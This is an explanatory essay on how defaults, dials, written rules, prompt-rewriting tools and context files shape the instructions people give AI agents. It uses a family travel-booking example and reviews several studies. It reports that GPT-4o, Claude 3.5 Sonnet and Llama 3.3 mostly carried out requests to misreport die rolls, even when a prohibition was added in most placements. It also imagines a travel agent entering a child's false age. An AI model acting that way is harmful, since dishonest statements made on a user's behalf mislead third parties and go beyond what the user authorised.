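Preset personalities lie somewhere in between. With ChatGPT's warmth setting, for example, users choose relative to a level that OpenAI has set. They see the tone in every answer, so they can easily tell if it annoys them, but they can't easily tell whether they would have preferred a different tone had the scale started elsewhere. If OpenAI changed the middle level, everyone who had left the setting on Default would get a different personality.

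Pre-written rules are harder to notice. When a command such as /init drafts a context file, the user has to read it all to find any line they disagree with, but can accept it without reading any of it. The unchanged Cursor files that Sun and colleagues counted are only a rough guide to how often people accept such drafts, because the files' owners may have written the rules themselves. The number of lines people delete from a machine-written draft in the first month would be more informative.

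### Settings that people can revise

The comparison with patients is weakest on feedback. An advance directive covers an event that happens once, when the patient will probably be unable to comment. Halpern and colleagues suggest that preferences about it are so easy to change because people rarely make such choices and don't find out whether they chose well. The mother finds out within a week whether she likes the hotel, and can change the setting before the next trip.

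The effect of a default can shrink considerably when people get more chances to act, as it did in retirement saving. Many US employers enrol workers in a savings plan unless they opt out, and early studies found large effects. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) examined what happened later in nine such plans. Employees left their jobs, often withdrawing the money when they did, and many opted out of automatic contribution increases. Choi and colleagues estimate that automatic enrolment raises saving by 0.6% of income in the long run. The earlier estimate was 2.2%, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. Some of that decline comes from job changes, which have no equivalent in agent settings, but it is still a reason not to judge a default by its first month.

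Being able to revise a setting only helps if the user can see its effects. The mother will notice a cold tone or a bad hotel, but not the cheaper three-star guesthouse that the agent never showed her, so she could keep "four stars" through many satisfactory holidays. For settings like that, a product could occasionally show what a different choice would have produced, such as the same week for 600 euros less.

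Users also discover some consequences of a pre-filled answer too late to correct them. Suppose the form preselects non-refundable bookings because they are cheaper. This works well for three summers, and each good trip gives her another reason to leave the setting alone. In the fourth summer, her father falls ill the week before they leave, and they have to cancel. She can change the setting for future trips, but she can't get a refund for this one.

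## Does the form of the question change what people ask an agent to do?

The mother's older child turned 12 in May, and the hotel charges adult prices from that age. If she gave her agent written rules, she could get the child's price only by telling it to enter the wrong age. If she instead had a dial running from "most comfort" to "lowest price" and turned it all the way to "lowest price", the agent might enter the wrong age without her mentioning it.

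Neither version of the question has a default answer, so any difference in what a user asks for comes from the question's form. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that about 75% of people asked a program to act honestly when they wrote rules for it, but only about 15% did when they set a dial. The second figure is harder to interpret than it looks, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest.

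### Ten die rolls

Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the results, earning one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported ten sixes earned 60. Researchers have used versions of this task in hundreds of studies, and cheating in it predicts dishonesty elsewhere, such as dodging fares on public transport.

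In the first study, the researchers randomly divided 597 Americans into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a simple program report for them, and each group instructed it differently.

The rules group told the program which number to report for each of the six possible rolls. The second group chose one of three datasets to train it on. In one dataset, the reports matched the rolls. In another, one of the five reports shown was too high, and in the last, every report was a 6. The third group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". The dial setting determined a target between 35 and 60, and the program adjusted the rolls until they added up to it.

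The second study, with 801 people, used the same methods but let people in the last three groups report the rolls themselves instead of using the program. About half of them used the program, and the results below cover only those people.

In both studies, 95% of the people who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The table shows what people who used the program asked it to do, with the first study's figure before the second's.

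| How people instructed the program | Honest | Partial cheating | Full cheating | Honest if people chose at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule for each number | 75%, 77% | 11%, 12% | 14%, 12% | Almost 0% |
| One of three datasets | 51%, 47% | 9%, 13% | 40%, 39% | 33% |
| A dial with seven positions | 12%, 16% | 59%, 40% | 29%, 43% | 14% |

### One honest position out of seven

Köbis and colleagues counted people as honest only if they set the dial to the far end, "maximize accuracy". They counted the other end as full cheating and the five positions in between as partial cheating. Someone who picked one of the seven positions at random would therefore count as honest 14% of the time, very close to the 12% and 16% in the results.

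But people weren't choosing at random. If they had been, 14% would also have chosen "maximize profit", but 29% chose it in the first study and 43% in the second. Carelessness can't explain much either. Of the people who reported the rolls themselves, 95% got all ten right, which someone clicking at random would almost never do. The first study assigned people to groups at random, so the dial group probably had about as few careless people.

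A more serious problem is that attentive people may not have thought of the middle positions as cheating. A dial between accuracy and profit looks like an ordinary trade-off, and someone who set it one notch away from "maximize accuracy" may have felt they were asking for a mostly accurate report. If the notches were evenly spaced, that setting added about four cents to the 35 cents expected from honest reporting. It still counted as partial cheating, as did a setting one notch below maximum profit. People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and the only honest setting was at one end of this dial.

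Full cheating is a fairer comparison because it means roughly the same thing in all three groups. By that measure, the dial and the datasets still led to at least twice as much cheating as the rules did. But the dial no longer looks worse than the datasets, since fewer people in the first study cheated fully with the dial (29%) than with the datasets (40%). The share of honest people fell from about 50% to about 15% mostly because of people who chose the middle of the dial.

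In one of two checks that might have helped here, the researchers changed the labels to "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", and got similar results. This makes it less likely that people misunderstood the word "accuracy", but there was still only one honest position in seven.

In the other check, they analysed the reported numbers instead of the three categories, so that a small exaggeration counted for less than a large one. The main findings held. However, the dial could only raise the total. Someone who chose dial positions at random would earn 47.5 cents on average, again assuming even spacing, while someone who typed random numbers would average 35 cents, the same as an honest person. Confusion would therefore look like cheating only when people used the dial.

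A switch with only two positions, accuracy and profit, would be a simpler test. If honesty still fell far below the 75% in the rules group, the number of positions on the dial couldn't be the reason. The researchers don't report trying this.

We also can't infer from the 15% how many people who set a real agent to "lowest price" want it to lie. In the die-roll task, lying is the only way to make more money. The mother's agent could save money by choosing an earlier flight, a smaller hotel or another week, and she may be thinking only of these when she turns the dial. If the agent then enters the wrong age, it does something her instructions didn't address and that she might well have forbidden if asked.

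### What people write in their own words

Most agents take written requests, so the next experiment matters more for everyday use. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for the same die-roll task, once for a person and once for a chatbot. They also had the participants report rolls themselves and, afterwards, say what numbers they had intended each agent to report.

By that measure, about 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as in the rules group. People asked for no more cheating from the chatbot than from another person. GPT-4 classified 26% of the instructions as dishonest, but human readers classified 40% that way, mainly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Some writers may have hinted at dishonesty and not admitted it later, or the readers may have been too suspicious.

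People can be as vague in an empty text box as they can with a dial. Anyone could have written "make me as much money as you can" and left the rest to the chatbot, but most people didn't. So the opportunity to be vague doesn't seem to be enough to produce the results seen with the dial. The dial also supplies the words "maximize profit", which someone facing an empty box has to think of.

However, this comparison is between separate experiments that differed in other ways. People in the written experiment also reported rolls themselves, which may have made them want to be consistent, and they had watched videos showing honest reporting, partial cheating and full cheating. Nobody randomly assigned people to a dial or a text box, so the gap between 85% and 25% is only a rough guide to the effect of the interface.

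The researchers then tried a more realistic task, in which people earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and had to declare their income and pay a 35% tax, which went to the Red Cross. They wrote instructions for both a person and a chatbot to declare the income for them. On average, they intended the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the person to declare 85.0%. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and neither human readers nor GPT-4 could detect it in the wording of the instructions.

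The tax experiment, sometimes described as a replication, repeated only the part with written instructions. Nobody declared income by setting a dial or choosing a dataset, so the evidence that these forms increase cheating comes entirely from die rolls, where participants could gain at most 25 cents.

Writing instructions can be hard even for a short task. Köbis and colleagues recruited 993 people and had to exclude 257 of them because their instructions made no sense for the task. Most of these people had asked the agent to do something it couldn't, such as apply the tax itself or change the tax rate. A form that asked only how much income to declare would probably have prevented many of these mistakes, though it might also have changed how many people cheated.

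### When the agent receives a dishonest request

How much cheating occurs also depends on whether the agent complies. When people wrote instructions for full cheating on the die rolls, GPT-4 complied 93% of the time and human agents 42%, even though the humans earned more for following the instructions. In the tax task, the figures were 61% and 26%. So people who request the same amount of cheating from machines and humans will get more of it from machines like these.

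The researchers also tested whether adding a sentence to the instructions would help. The sentence was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a reminder that misreporting the rolls is dishonest, or a prohibition: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They put each sentence either in the developer's hidden instructions to the model or at the end of the user's message.

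Of the six combinations, the prohibition at the end of the user's message worked best. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, mostly reported the die rolls honestly with any of them, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 mostly kept cheating with the other five. GPT-4 had written the general reminder by summarising the values that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic say they hold. One of the researchers told Scientific American that the companies' own language didn't deter the models from cheating.

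People who want to cheat won't add such a sentence themselves, so the software would have to add it. Somebody would also have to write a suitable prohibition for every kind of task. A travel company could easily add "Do not enter false ages", but only if it anticipated that users might lie about ages. The models in these tests date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may respond differently to both the dishonest requests and the added sentences.

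### Do vague controls give people cover?

Köbis and colleagues explain their results by most people's dislike of thinking of themselves as dishonest. A rule such as "when the roll is 1, report 6" states the lie explicitly, so writing it feels much like lying. With a dial, people can ask for profit and let the machine work out how to get it. In *Tempted to cheat?*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's interview with two of the researchers, Zoe Rahwan compares this to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and ignoring how they do it.

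Both studies found a difference between the rules and the two vaguer methods, which fits this explanation. Several other results fit it less well.

Honesty fell from 95% among people who reported the rolls themselves to about 75% among people who wrote rules for a program. The researchers had expected the two groups to be about equally honest, since someone writing a rule has to state the lie just as plainly. Handing the task to a program seems to make some people more willing to cheat, even when they have to spell everything out.

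They also expected more people to use the program when it had a dial or datasets, since these made it easier to cheat without saying so. But in the second study, about half of each group used it, whichever method it offered. People evidently didn't seek out a way to cheat without saying so, though many used one once they had it. Answers to questions about guilt and responsibility at the end of the experiments didn't show a clear pattern either.

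The most direct test is *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, by Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, a team that included two of the researchers behind the original experiments. They used a similar task and varied two things: whether participants were told how each setting would make the program behave, and whether they saw neutral labels such as "maximize profit" or labels such as "maximize cheating".

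The information didn't reduce cheating, although people read it and understood it. The new labels reduced it substantially.

In the first result, participants knew what the machine would do, and it made no difference. This makes it less likely that people cheat with a dial because they are confused about what it does. It also counts against one version of the moral explanation, in which people rely on not knowing exactly what the machine will do. Whether anything in the interface calls the option cheating seems to matter more.

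The label may also have had a simpler effect. "Maximize profit" could sound like a permitted strategy in a game, especially one in which researchers pay a few cents per point, while "maximize cheating" makes the researchers' disapproval clear. People who avoided "maximize cheating" may have been following what they took to be the rules rather than protecting their view of themselves. Either way, "maximize profit" isn't really neutral, because it leaves out the only way the program can increase profit.

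For the mother's agent, this suggests that a help page explaining the price dial would do little. A question such as "Shall I tell the hotel that your son is 11?" might do more, because she would have to agree to a specific false statement. Nobody seems to have tested such a question. It might work less well than having her write the statement herself, since approving a sentence takes less thought than writing one. But it would at least help a parent who had never meant the agent to lie.

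Köbis also calls in the interview for limits on vague instructions that state only a goal, particularly in finance, healthcare and law enforcement. The evidence for such a rule is still thin. The two main studies agree closely, but the same team ran both, and no independent group seems to have repeated them. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), who include one of the leaders of the original experiments, still list the effect of delegation on honesty as an open question in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites the result but is a theoretical paper about how the spread of moral AI agents would change the payoffs from behaving well.

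A ban on vague goals would also have drawbacks. People often give an agent a goal because they don't know how to reach it, and writing every rule in advance would defeat the purpose of delegating. It may be more practical to let people set the goal and have the agent ask before it says anything false on their behalf.

### Requirements or ideas

Labels can also affect whoever carries out the instructions. In experiments by the software researchers Rahul Mohanani, Paul Ralph and colleagues, people designed a product from a list of wishes. Designs tended to be less original when the list was headed "requirements" than when the same wishes were presented as "ideas".

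These designers were people, and an AI agent may respond differently. But many interfaces label the box the user types in, and the label could change how the agent interprets the words. If the mother types "sea view" into a box labelled "requirements", the agent may rule out every hotel without a sea view, including the only hotel with a ground-floor room. If the box is labelled "ideas", the agent may treat the ground-floor room as optional too. She could avoid both problems if the form let her mark which wishes she would give up first.

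### Which path do you prefer?

People also tell AI systems what they want by comparing examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two examples of an AI system's behaviour and say which they prefer. Software uses many of these comparisons to estimate a reward function, a formula for scoring behaviour. The system then learns to behave in ways that score well.

Software that turns people's choices into a formula needs an assumption about how people choose, called a preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could get people to choose the way the software assumes.

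In the main experiments, people compared short routes taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. For example, a vehicle starts ten moves from its destination. On one route, it makes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. On the other, it makes three moves towards the destination and picks up no coins. The three preference models evaluate these routes as follows.

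- **Partial return** counts only the points earned on the route shown. The detour scores −1 and the direct route −3, so a person who chooses this way prefers the detour.
- **Regret** measures how many points the vehicle's decisions cost compared with the best possible decisions. After the detour, the vehicle can finish with 36 points at most. After the direct route, it can still finish with 40. The detour therefore has a regret of 4 and the direct route a regret of 0, so the direct route is better.
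- **Change in expected return** adds the points earned on the route to the change in what the vehicle can expect to earn from then on. The detour scores −4 and the direct route 0, so the direct route is better again.

The last two models can differ only when luck is involved. If a vehicle takes a sensible gamble and loses, its regret is zero because the decision was good, but its change in expected return is poor because it ended up in a bad position. All three models also allow for some inconsistency, predicting that people will usually choose the better route, and more reliably when the difference is large.

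Because the researchers taught all participants how the scoring worked, they knew what participants were supposed to value. They could then test whether training or a different question changed how people turned the same values into choices.

### Training people and rewording the question

In the training experiment, the researchers taught one group to calculate partial return and another to calculate regret. People practised with feedback and then compared 50 pairs of routes. Both groups' choices matched the model they had learned much more closely than an untrained group's did, although each group had only ten people.

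The training transferred less well to a new game, in which a spaceship had to reach Earth and the scoring was different. People trained in partial return still followed it, but people trained in regret followed regret no more closely than untrained people did. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game wore people out. Untrained people already chose largely in line with regret, which also left less room for improvement.

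Rewording the question is much easier than training people. The standard question was "Which path do you prefer?" One group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which should favour partial return. Another saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which should favour regret. With nine people in each group, both questions moved choices slightly in the intended direction, but only the effect of the question about immediate outcomes was statistically significant.

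The researchers then added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and tried the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped it would make people consider where the vehicle ended up, in line with change in expected return. It had no significant effect in that direction, but it moved people significantly towards the regret model, which the researchers hadn't predicted.

These effects are less certain than the significance tests suggest. The tests treated each comparison as a separate piece of evidence, but each person made dozens of them. One or two people with unusual habits could easily shift the result for a group of nine or ten.

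People's choices also didn't always make better training data when they followed a model more closely. People who had learned to follow partial return made choices that fitted that model well in the original game, but the reward functions the software learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly. Rewording the question helped in the game without tunnels, where the software more often learned a reward function that led to nearly ideal routes.

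The participants compared behaviours, and none of them wrote an instruction. The closest parallel in an agent product is feedback after a task. The mother's agent might show her last summer's non-refundable booking beside a refundable one that would have cost 200 euros more. If it asks which booking turned out better, she will probably choose the cheaper one, because nobody fell ill. If it asks which was the better decision, she may think of her father's health and choose the refundable one. The agent would keep making non-refundable bookings if it learned from the first answer, but would stop if it learned from the second.

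In the grid experiments, the scoring stayed the same whichever question people were asked, so a change in their answers didn't mean that they valued different things. The mother has no such scoring for holidays. If she answers the two questions differently, the agent can't tell whether one answer misrepresents what she wants or whether she hadn't decided until it asked.

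## What happens when software writes or rewrites the instructions?

Suppose the travel agent's text box has an "Improve" button. The mother types her request for a week by the sea and presses it. The software adds headings for travellers, dates and budget, and changes "somewhere the kids will like" to "a family resort with a pool and a children's club". The new version looks much more complete than hers, but it still doesn't mention her father or the stairs, because the software had only what she typed.

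In two trials, chatbot users produced higher-scoring work when software helped write their prompts, although both trials have weaknesses. People who wanted one exact result did worse when software rewrote their prompts without telling them. In programming, context files written by AI made coding agents more expensive to run without making them measurably more successful.

### Four degrees of help

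The lightest kind of help is suggesting a prompt. In Claude Code, a new session opens with a greyed-out example command based on files the user has worked on recently, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. After Claude responds, the software can suggest what to ask next, such as the next step of a longer job. Users press Tab to put the suggestion in the input box and Enter to send it, or start typing to dismiss it. After many unused suggestions in a row, the software shows fewer.

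Software can also complete a sentence that the user has started, and may supply the details once the user has picked the subject. If the mother types "a hotel with" and sees "a pool and a sea view", she can accept two requirements with one keystroke. Completions like this may also shift her opinion of what makes a good hotel.

A tool can go further by rewriting the user's whole request and returning a new version, which the user can read and edit before the agent acts on it.

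When software rewrites a prompt out of the user's sight, the new version goes straight to the model. ChatGPT's deep research feature, an agent that can spend tens of minutes searching for sources and writing a report, appears to work this way. OpenAI's *Deep research* explains that an intermediate model asks clarifying questions, turns the request and the answers into a more detailed prompt, and passes that to the research model. It doesn't mention the user approving the new prompt.

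Developers who build their own products on the same research models get no prompt rewriting unless they add it. OpenAI warns them that these models start work without asking for missing information. The same sentence could therefore reach the model unchanged in one product and much expanded in another, and the user may have no way to tell.

### Inside a rewriting tool

Anthropic makes a rewriting tool for developers, who often write a prompt once and reuse it thousands of times. The user submits a prompt and can add comments on what is going wrong, sample inputs and ideal answers. According to Anthropic's *Prompt improver*, the software then works in four steps:

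1. It finds any examples in the prompt and extracts them.
2. It drafts a new version with clear sections, separated by tags that mark where each part begins and ends.
3. It adds detailed instructions for reasoning through the task.
4. It updates the examples so that they demonstrate this reasoning.

Suppose a travel company has a prompt that sorts hotel reviews into complaints and praise. The improved version might separate the review from the instructions, tell Claude to list the relevant sentences before deciding, and include a sample review sorted that way. The developer can watch the rewriting steps as they happen and then review the result. Anthropic warns that the new prompts produce longer and slower responses, and suggests simpler ones where speed or cost matters.

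These steps mostly change how the prompt is organised and how Claude should think. The user has to supply knowledge of what the answer should contain, for instance by commenting that summaries are too basic for expert readers. Anthropic recommends such comments but doesn't require them. A user who can't say what is wrong may get a tidier prompt with the same gaps.

Tidying alone probably does little for a capable agent, since the style of the wording hardly mattered in the RealSWE tests.

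Anthropic also offers a prompt generator, which writes a first draft for people who don't yet have a prompt to improve. Anthropic's *Prompting tools* presents it as a solution to the "blank page problem" and a starting point for testing. Like the improver, it has to guess whatever a brief task description leaves out.

### Better output and happier users

Research teams at Seoul National University and the University of Bayreuth have each built a prompting tool called PromptPilot. The Seoul tool suggests prompts, while the Bayreuth tool asks questions and rewrites drafts.

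In *PromptPilot*, Kim, Eun and colleagues (2025) tested the Seoul tool with 273 people who didn't use language models daily. Everyone used a chatbot to explore a topic of their choice, plan a surprise party for a friend and design an app for teenagers. One group wrote all their own prompts. Another saw three suggested prompts at every turn. The third could type a few keywords and press a "magic wand" that turned them into prompts. For example, "DIY, painting" produced a question about how to work painting into the party's theme.

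Graders scored the final answers of 15 people from each group. The average was 7.5 out of 10 with suggested prompts, 7.4 with the wand and 4.4 without help. Yet the three groups gave the chatbot similar ratings for satisfaction and usefulness, roughly 6 out of 7. That isn't very surprising, because nobody had used another version to compare theirs with.

The gap in quality is more than two standard deviations, which is large enough to warrant some suspicion. For comparison, the planning scaffold tested by Kewenig and colleagues improved people's briefs by 0.29 standard deviations. The published statistics also contain at least one mistake. The paper reports that the type of help explained about 62% of the variation in how many words people typed, but the test result printed beside that figure implies about 2%.

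The researchers had also given the tool a detailed description of each task, because its suggestions were often irrelevant when people typed only a few keywords. The descriptions included the facts that the party was a surprise and that the app was for teenagers. An agent wouldn't have this advantage. A travel agent's software, for example, has no such description of the mother's family.

People readily accepted the suggestions. When the software offered prompts at every turn, it had written 53% of the prompts people sent. In the wand group, the figure was 23% because people seldom used the wand. When they did, they sent what it produced 90% of the time. Asking people to start with keywords therefore led them to write more of their prompts themselves, and the graders saw no loss of quality.

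The Bayreuth tool checks a draft for gaps, such as a missing audience, and asks the user about them. It then offers a rewritten prompt, which the user can edit, and summarizes the improvements. In *PromptPilot: Improving Human-AI Collaboration*, Gutheil, Müller and colleagues (2025) had 80 people use a chatbot for three writing tasks and gave the tool to 40 of them at random. The median score was 78.3 out of 100 with the tool and 61.7 without it.

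This result is more believable but not very firm. It was only just statistically significant in a one-sided test for improvement, and of the three tasks, only the social media thread showed a reliable gain. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored the answers. Two of its five criteria were depth and detail, which favour the long answers that long prompts tend to produce. People could also send only one prompt per task, so they couldn't repair a poor first attempt as they could in an ordinary chat.

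Users of the Bayreuth tool strongly agreed that it had improved their work and saved them time. But they had done all three tasks with it, so they were guessing how the work would have gone without it.

*PromptHelper*, by contrast, measured only what people thought. Kim, Teleki and Caverlee (2026) had 32 people do four short writing tasks with a chatbot, two with a panel of suggested follow-up prompts and two without. With the panel, people felt better able to explore ideas. They also felt better able to express themselves, though the difference was reliable only for the academic tasks. Their ratings of workload, ease of use and whether the results were worth the effort didn't change.

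Most of the 32 people said they edited the suggestions or used them for inspiration, so they spent less effort thinking of prompts and more on judging them. Nobody graded the texts, and people knew when the panel was on, which may have encouraged them to report that it helped.

PromptHelper's good ratings are weak evidence that it improved anyone's writing. In the Seoul trial, as with the planning scaffold, users' ratings didn't reflect the improvement in their work.

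The trials also provide little evidence about missing preferences. In Bayreuth, the on-screen assignment contained the information people needed. They couldn't copy it, so the tool's questions helped them put it into their prompts. The mother has no such assignment to consult, so the questions would help her only if one happened to be about stairs.

Suggestions can draw on what the mother has written before, which is closer to her own wishes. *Promptile* (2026) describes a browser extension that retrieves fragments of a user's past prompts for the user to inspect, edit and insert. If the mother had mentioned the stairs when she booked last year's holiday, a tool like this could retrieve that fragment. ChatGPT's memory can do something similar automatically, but showing her the fragment lets her remove it when her father isn't coming.

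### Rewriting that users don't see

Jahani, Manning and colleagues ran the largest experiment on hidden rewriting, reported in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024). They asked 1,893 people to use an image generator to reproduce a target image, such as an architectural photograph, as closely as possible. Each person had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was among the top fifth.

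The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three systems without telling them which. The first was DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI model. The second was the newer DALL-E 3, with a hidden instruction to leave the user's prompt unchanged. The third was DALL-E 3 as OpenAI supplied it to developers, in which GPT-4 rewrote every prompt before the image model received it, usually by adding detail or rearranging the wording. Software then scored how similar each image was to the target.

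DALL-E 3 produced modestly closer matches than DALL-E 2, by about 0.19 standard deviations, when it received people's own words. When GPT-4 secretly rewrote those words first, DALL-E 3 still beat DALL-E 2, but its advantage shrank by 58% (plausible range 40% to 76%). The researchers read the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

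To find where the newer model's advantage came from, the researchers also ran the prompts people had written for DALL-E 2 on DALL-E 3. The images improved by only about half of the full difference between the two models. The other half came from people adapting to the better model. Those who used DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer, and they more often refined a previous prompt instead of starting again. Their prompts gave no measurable benefit when the researchers ran them on DALL-E 2, so people had learned something specific to DALL-E 3.

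Hidden rewriting may interfere with that learning. Someone who changes one word and gets a very different picture will assume the word made the difference, when GPT-4 may have rewritten the whole sentence differently the second time. The experiment didn't separate this effect from the harm done by the altered prompts.

The result may not apply to other tasks or newer models. The task was unusually hard for a rewriter because people wanted one exact image, which GPT-4 wasn't given. Someone who types "a dog on a beach" and would accept any attractive picture might well prefer the expanded prompt. The data also come from December 2023, and newer models may preserve the user's meaning better. On the other hand, the hidden instruction didn't stop all the rewriting in the comparison group, so the full effect may have been larger than 58%.

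People who instruct agents are often flexible about some details and exact about others. The mother doesn't much mind which resort she gets, so a rewriter could help by filling in what families usually like. But she is exact about the stairs. Suppose she does ask for "a ground-floor room" and the software changes this to "accessible accommodation". The agent books a fifth-floor room in a hotel with a lift, and her father is stuck when the lift breaks down. She would conclude from the booking that the agent had ignored her, and might repeat the same words more firmly next time.

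If the software showed her the rewrite, she would at least have a chance to catch the change. She might still miss it in a page of well-written text, so the software should mark what it has added or altered. It could also send the agent her original sentence with the new version and tell the agent to follow the original where they differ. The agent would then know that she had asked for the ground floor and that the children's club was the software's guess.

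### Context files written by the agent

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar, tested whether context files that agents draft with commands such as /init work as well for agents as files that developers write. The researchers collected 138 programming tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had already added a context file.

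Four agents attempted each task three times: once without a context file, once with a file generated by the command that the agent's maker recommends, and once with the project developers' own file. The agents were Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with the smaller GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed a set of tests. The researchers also tried generated files on 300 tasks from popular projects that had no context file.

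| Compared with having no file | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated file, 300 tasks from popular projects | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated file, 138 tasks from lesser-known projects | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Developers' file, the same 138 tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 | +19% |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the file had no effect, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. None of the three changes in success is close to that threshold, but the rise in cost for generated files was very unlikely to be chance.

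Accounts of this study differ because its summary has changed. In an abstract on their research group's website, Gloaguen and colleagues write that context files "generally reduce task success rates". In the newer version of the paper, they conclude only that the files don't generally improve success rates, which fits the figures better. An experiment of this size could easily miss a gain or loss of a few points, so it doesn't show that the files have no effect.

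The only significant difference in success was that agents did better with the developers' files than with generated ones (p = 0.038), by about 4.4 points according to the figures in the table. The paper's introduction gives the gap as 7%, perhaps because it was calculated differently. The researchers made four comparisons of success rates, and this difference would not be significant under a common correction for that, which requires a p-value below about 0.013.

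### Why the files added work

The context files affected what the agents did. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python projects, 1.6 times per task on average when a file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when none did. Agents with a context file also ran more tests, searched more and read more files. All of this costs money, and some of it may have been unnecessary for the task.

Most of the generated context files included an overview of the project, meant to help agents find their way around. Gloaguen and colleagues counted how many steps agents took to reach a file that the real solution had changed, and the overviews didn't noticeably reduce that number. GPT-5.1 mini took longer, because it searched for the context file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, although the software had already given it the contents.

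Having stronger models write the files didn't solve the problem. It helped the two weaker agents slightly on the popular projects and hurt them slightly on the others. Using another company's instructions for generating the file made no consistent difference, and neither did removing particular kinds of content.

A likely reason is that a generated file contains little that the agent couldn't find for itself. The software writes the file by reading the project, and the agent can read the same project when it starts work. A developer can add information that isn't written down anywhere, such as that one large customer still depends on an old file format. Similarly, the travel software can rearrange the words in the mother's request but can't learn about her father from them.

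The study may also understate how much context files help. Before the agents started, another AI had turned each task into a detailed description, averaging 212 words, that included the expected behaviour and a specification. Real requests are usually much less detailed, which leaves more for a context file to supply.

The tests also checked only whether the code worked, but developers write many of their rules for other reasons, such as keeping the code consistent or secure. An agent that follows the project's naming rules has done what the developers wanted, even if it solves no more tasks than before.

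### Why another study found faster agents

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a more favourable result in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They had Codex, using the model GPT-5.2-Codex, recreate 124 small changes to ten software projects, with and without each project's own AGENTS.md. With the file, the median running time fell 28.6%, from 99 seconds to 70, and the median amount of text the agent generated fell 16.6%.

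Both studies can be right, partly because they measured different things. Lulla and colleagues measured time and the amount of text processed, but didn't test whether the code was correct. They looked through 50 of the results only to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt. An agent could finish sooner without being more likely to succeed, perhaps even because it checked less.

Faster work also doesn't necessarily cost less. Most of the text a coding agent processes is text it reads, and when that text is counted, the median total per run rose by 1.3% with the file. The average fell by about 10%, mainly because a few runs with very high totals processed less text.

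The two studies also used different tasks and files. Lulla and colleagues chose changes of at most 100 lines, while those in the ETH study averaged 119 lines and ran to almost 2,000. Lulla and colleagues also kept only projects whose AGENTS.md described the project, its structure and its coding conventions, which excluded some of the files least likely to help. A good description of the project may save an agent a large part of the work on a small change.

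Some of the conflict remains despite these differences. In the ETH study, Codex with GPT-5.2 took slightly more steps with the developers' files, and its average cost rose from $0.38 to $0.54 per task, though with wide margins of error. Lulla and colleagues suspect that context files save time because the agent needs to explore less, but they didn't test this. The ETH researchers found that agents explored more when they had a file. An experiment that measured time, cost and correctness on the same tasks would help settle the question.

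### How the official advice holds up

AI companies encourage developers to use context files, and several provide a command to generate one. The ETH results give little support for using generated files. Gloaguen and colleagues advise leaving them out for now and limiting human-written ones to instructions the agent needs and can't find in the project's README, the introductory file meant for people.

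Official advice on what to include is mixed. Guidance for the AGENTS.md format recommends a project overview, and the built-in instructions that Codex and Qwen Code used to generate their files also called for one. The ETH results support this recommendation least. Claude Code's instructions fit the evidence better because they called for only a high-level overview and discouraged listing parts of the project that an agent could easily discover.

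Anthropic's advice to add a line when Claude makes the same mistake twice fits the findings better, because a repeated mistake is good evidence that the agent can't work something out for itself. The agent still has to make the mistake twice first, which is acceptable when it breaks a naming rule but not when it deletes customer records. Developers should write rules against serious mistakes like that in advance, and enforce them with permission settings where they can.

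Kearns's test is whether knowing a line would change what the agent does. It makes sense to ask as well whether the developer would want that change on most tasks. The uv result shows that a line can change an agent's behaviour a great deal, but the cost figures show that the change isn't always worth it. A rule to run every test after every edit would pass Kearns's test but could waste an hour of testing after a spelling correction.

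A developer who already has a generated file could review it using both questions. The folder description and general advice about writing clean code can probably go. If the software has found an unusual build command, it may be worth keeping. The developer can then add the large customer's old file format, which the software couldn't have known about.

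## Can designers steer which preferences end up in the instructions?

A travel company that earns more from resorts than from guesthouses could use its guidance to get more customers to ask its agent for resorts, without telling them anything false. In experiments on essay writing, AI suggestions changed what people wrote and, to a lesser extent, what they said they believed afterwards. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced, and warnings made no difference in the one experiment that tried them. But participants were writing opinions on public issues, not instructions for an agent, so the results are only a rough guide to how suggestions would affect instructions.

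### Steering without lying

The simplest way for the company to steer is to choose which topics the form asks about. The travel form, for example, asked about hotel class but not about stairs. The company makes no claim by including or omitting a topic, so it can steer users this way without saying anything false.

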